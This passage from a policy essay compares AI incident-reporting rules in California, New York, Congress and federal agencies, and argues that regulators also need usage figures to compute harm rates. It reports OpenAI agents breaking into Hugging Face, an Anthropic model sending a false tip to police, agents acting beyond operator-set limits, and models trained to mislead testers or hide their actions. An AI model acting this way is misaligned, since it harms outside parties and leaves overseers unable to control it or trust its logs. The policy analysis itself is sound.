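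California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), while New York's law allows less time. New York's law, unlike California's, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

A New York report must contain four things, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists them:

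- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

The fourth item would help an analyst separate internal incidents from those involving customers, but no item on the list shows how much internal or customer use there was. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could write this summary without saying how many agents it runs or for how long.

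New York and California do not require usage figures under their reporting rules for rare events. The omission matters little for a catastrophe, because no one would wait for usage figures before responding to an AI system that had helped to kill 50 people. They would be most useful for common harms, such as bad advice about suicide or a false match by facial recognition. These laws hardly cover those harms, and neither state has a general rule that requires reporting them.

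The threshold can also exclude serious events that harm no one physically. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, so an analyst comparing the two official files would find one more incident in Europe, although both files cover the same company and agents.

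#### Proposals in Congress

Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333 on June 18, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, support a national database of AI flaws. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

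This makes the proposed database quite different from AIID. One flaw might harm nobody or a million people, so dividing the number of flaws by the number of conversations would not give a harm rate. The bill would also have NIST assess whether voluntary tracking of actual incidents would be useful and worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. The bill mentions measures of "severity or risk" for deciding which flaws to fix first. Calculating such measures properly would take usage data, which the bill doesn't tell companies to provide.

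A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), followed a week later. It appears to be the bill described in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would apply its incident-reporting duties from the day a developer crosses a threshold for the computing power used in training. Training compute is a poor guide to use, because a model can cross the threshold before it has any customers and a smaller model used by millions can stay below it. None of these bills has become law.

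#### The White House and the October practices

The White House's demand that developers disclose incidents immediately is broad but vague. Hoefer reports that the task force behind it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process. The following day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents.

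The practices define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that no one told it to take, and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. It counts even if no one outside the company is affected. The definition is not meant to cover cases where an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

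These definitions would make incident counts more consistent. Under the practices, companies should also keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. A company with such logs could probably also count its agents' runs, but Hoefer describes no request for that number.

Prompt disclosure also depends on prompt detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October. This would be a fairly quick report under a rule that measures delay from detection, but the July count would have been one too low for more than two months.

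### Whether the reformers ask for exposure data

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, published its proposals in September 2026 in response to the gaps that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of the worst cases, better ways to tell which agent did what, and pilot schemes to protect companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends requiring developers to fix failures and share the lessons.

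GovAI does not ask for exposure data in any of its seven recommendations. The closest recommendation is to specify which data developers must preserve, and regulators could include the number of runs in that list.

Widening the duty to cover near misses would make that number more important. Suppose a company reports 30 near misses from 100,000 test runs in one quarter and 60 from 300,000 in the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 per 1,000 runs. A regulator that receives only the reports would see the count double without knowing that the rate had fallen. It might penalise the company for testing more, which would discourage tests that find such problems.

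In a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They propose cheaper ways to report and strong conflict-of-interest standards. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can reward them for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to limit this.

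They don't ask for exposure data in their main arguments either, though a regulator couldn't apply their proposed risk criteria without knowing how people use agents. Their point about misleading models also applies to rates calculated from logs, because if an agent can hide what it did, reviewers will undercount harms even if the company counts runs accurately.

### Security incidents first, or usage figures first

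McGregor advises governments to start by collecting data on AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. His reasons are mainly political. Governments have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. Collecting data on harms is more contentious because it can increase powerful companies' legal liability. He also asks governments to label these collections clearly as security data, so that no one mistakes them for a record of all AI incidents.

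The Hugging Face case supports this advice. Investigators could learn a great deal from one break-in, and other companies could use the lessons at once. A usage report would not have revealed the break-in. If regulators can require only one new thing of companies that build autonomous agents, prompt and detailed incident reports would be more useful than a total of agent hours.

But security is a poor place to start for measuring rates, because failed attacks often go unreported. Security reports would also leave out most of the harms that dominate the debate over chatbots. A government that followed McGregor's sequence might have detailed records of break-ins for years before it learned anything about bad advice to teenagers.

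Mengesha and colleagues call separating exposure from reporting and harm "a requirement of any monitoring regime", which supports collecting usage data from the start. Starting early also has a practical benefit, because editors and courts often uncover incidents years after they happened, and no one can count past conversations once a company has deleted its logs. No usage figure exists for the years before TruDi had AI, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Monthly usage totals that began in 2027 would still be useful for an incident that came to light in 2030.

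Requiring companies to report usage would also avoid part of the liability problem, because a company that reports 400 million conversations is not admitting to harming anyone. But the requirement would face other objections. The FDA dropped its distribution figures over concerns about feasibility and usefulness, and NHTSA has declined to require every driverless-car company to report its miles. Legislators would have to choose a unit of usage for each kind of product, and companies would resist disclosing how well their products sell.

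The defibrillator comparison is another reason not to rely on usage figures alone. If a government required usage totals but left it to journalists to report harms, uneven reporting would also distort the resulting rates.

McGregor's order seems right for deciding which events companies should report first, but it doesn't justify delaying usage figures. Companies could report events and usage to different officials on different forms. Usage reporting may be the more urgent of the two for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, because surveys and log audits can reveal some of the harms.

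New York may be the easiest place to try a usage-reporting requirement. Its law creates a registration programme that collects corporate information from developers, and Wiley notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. No one has tested whether that power extends to usage figures. The office can also accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If New York asked for usage figures in its incident reports but accepted a federal form without them, companies could omit the figures by choosing the federal form.
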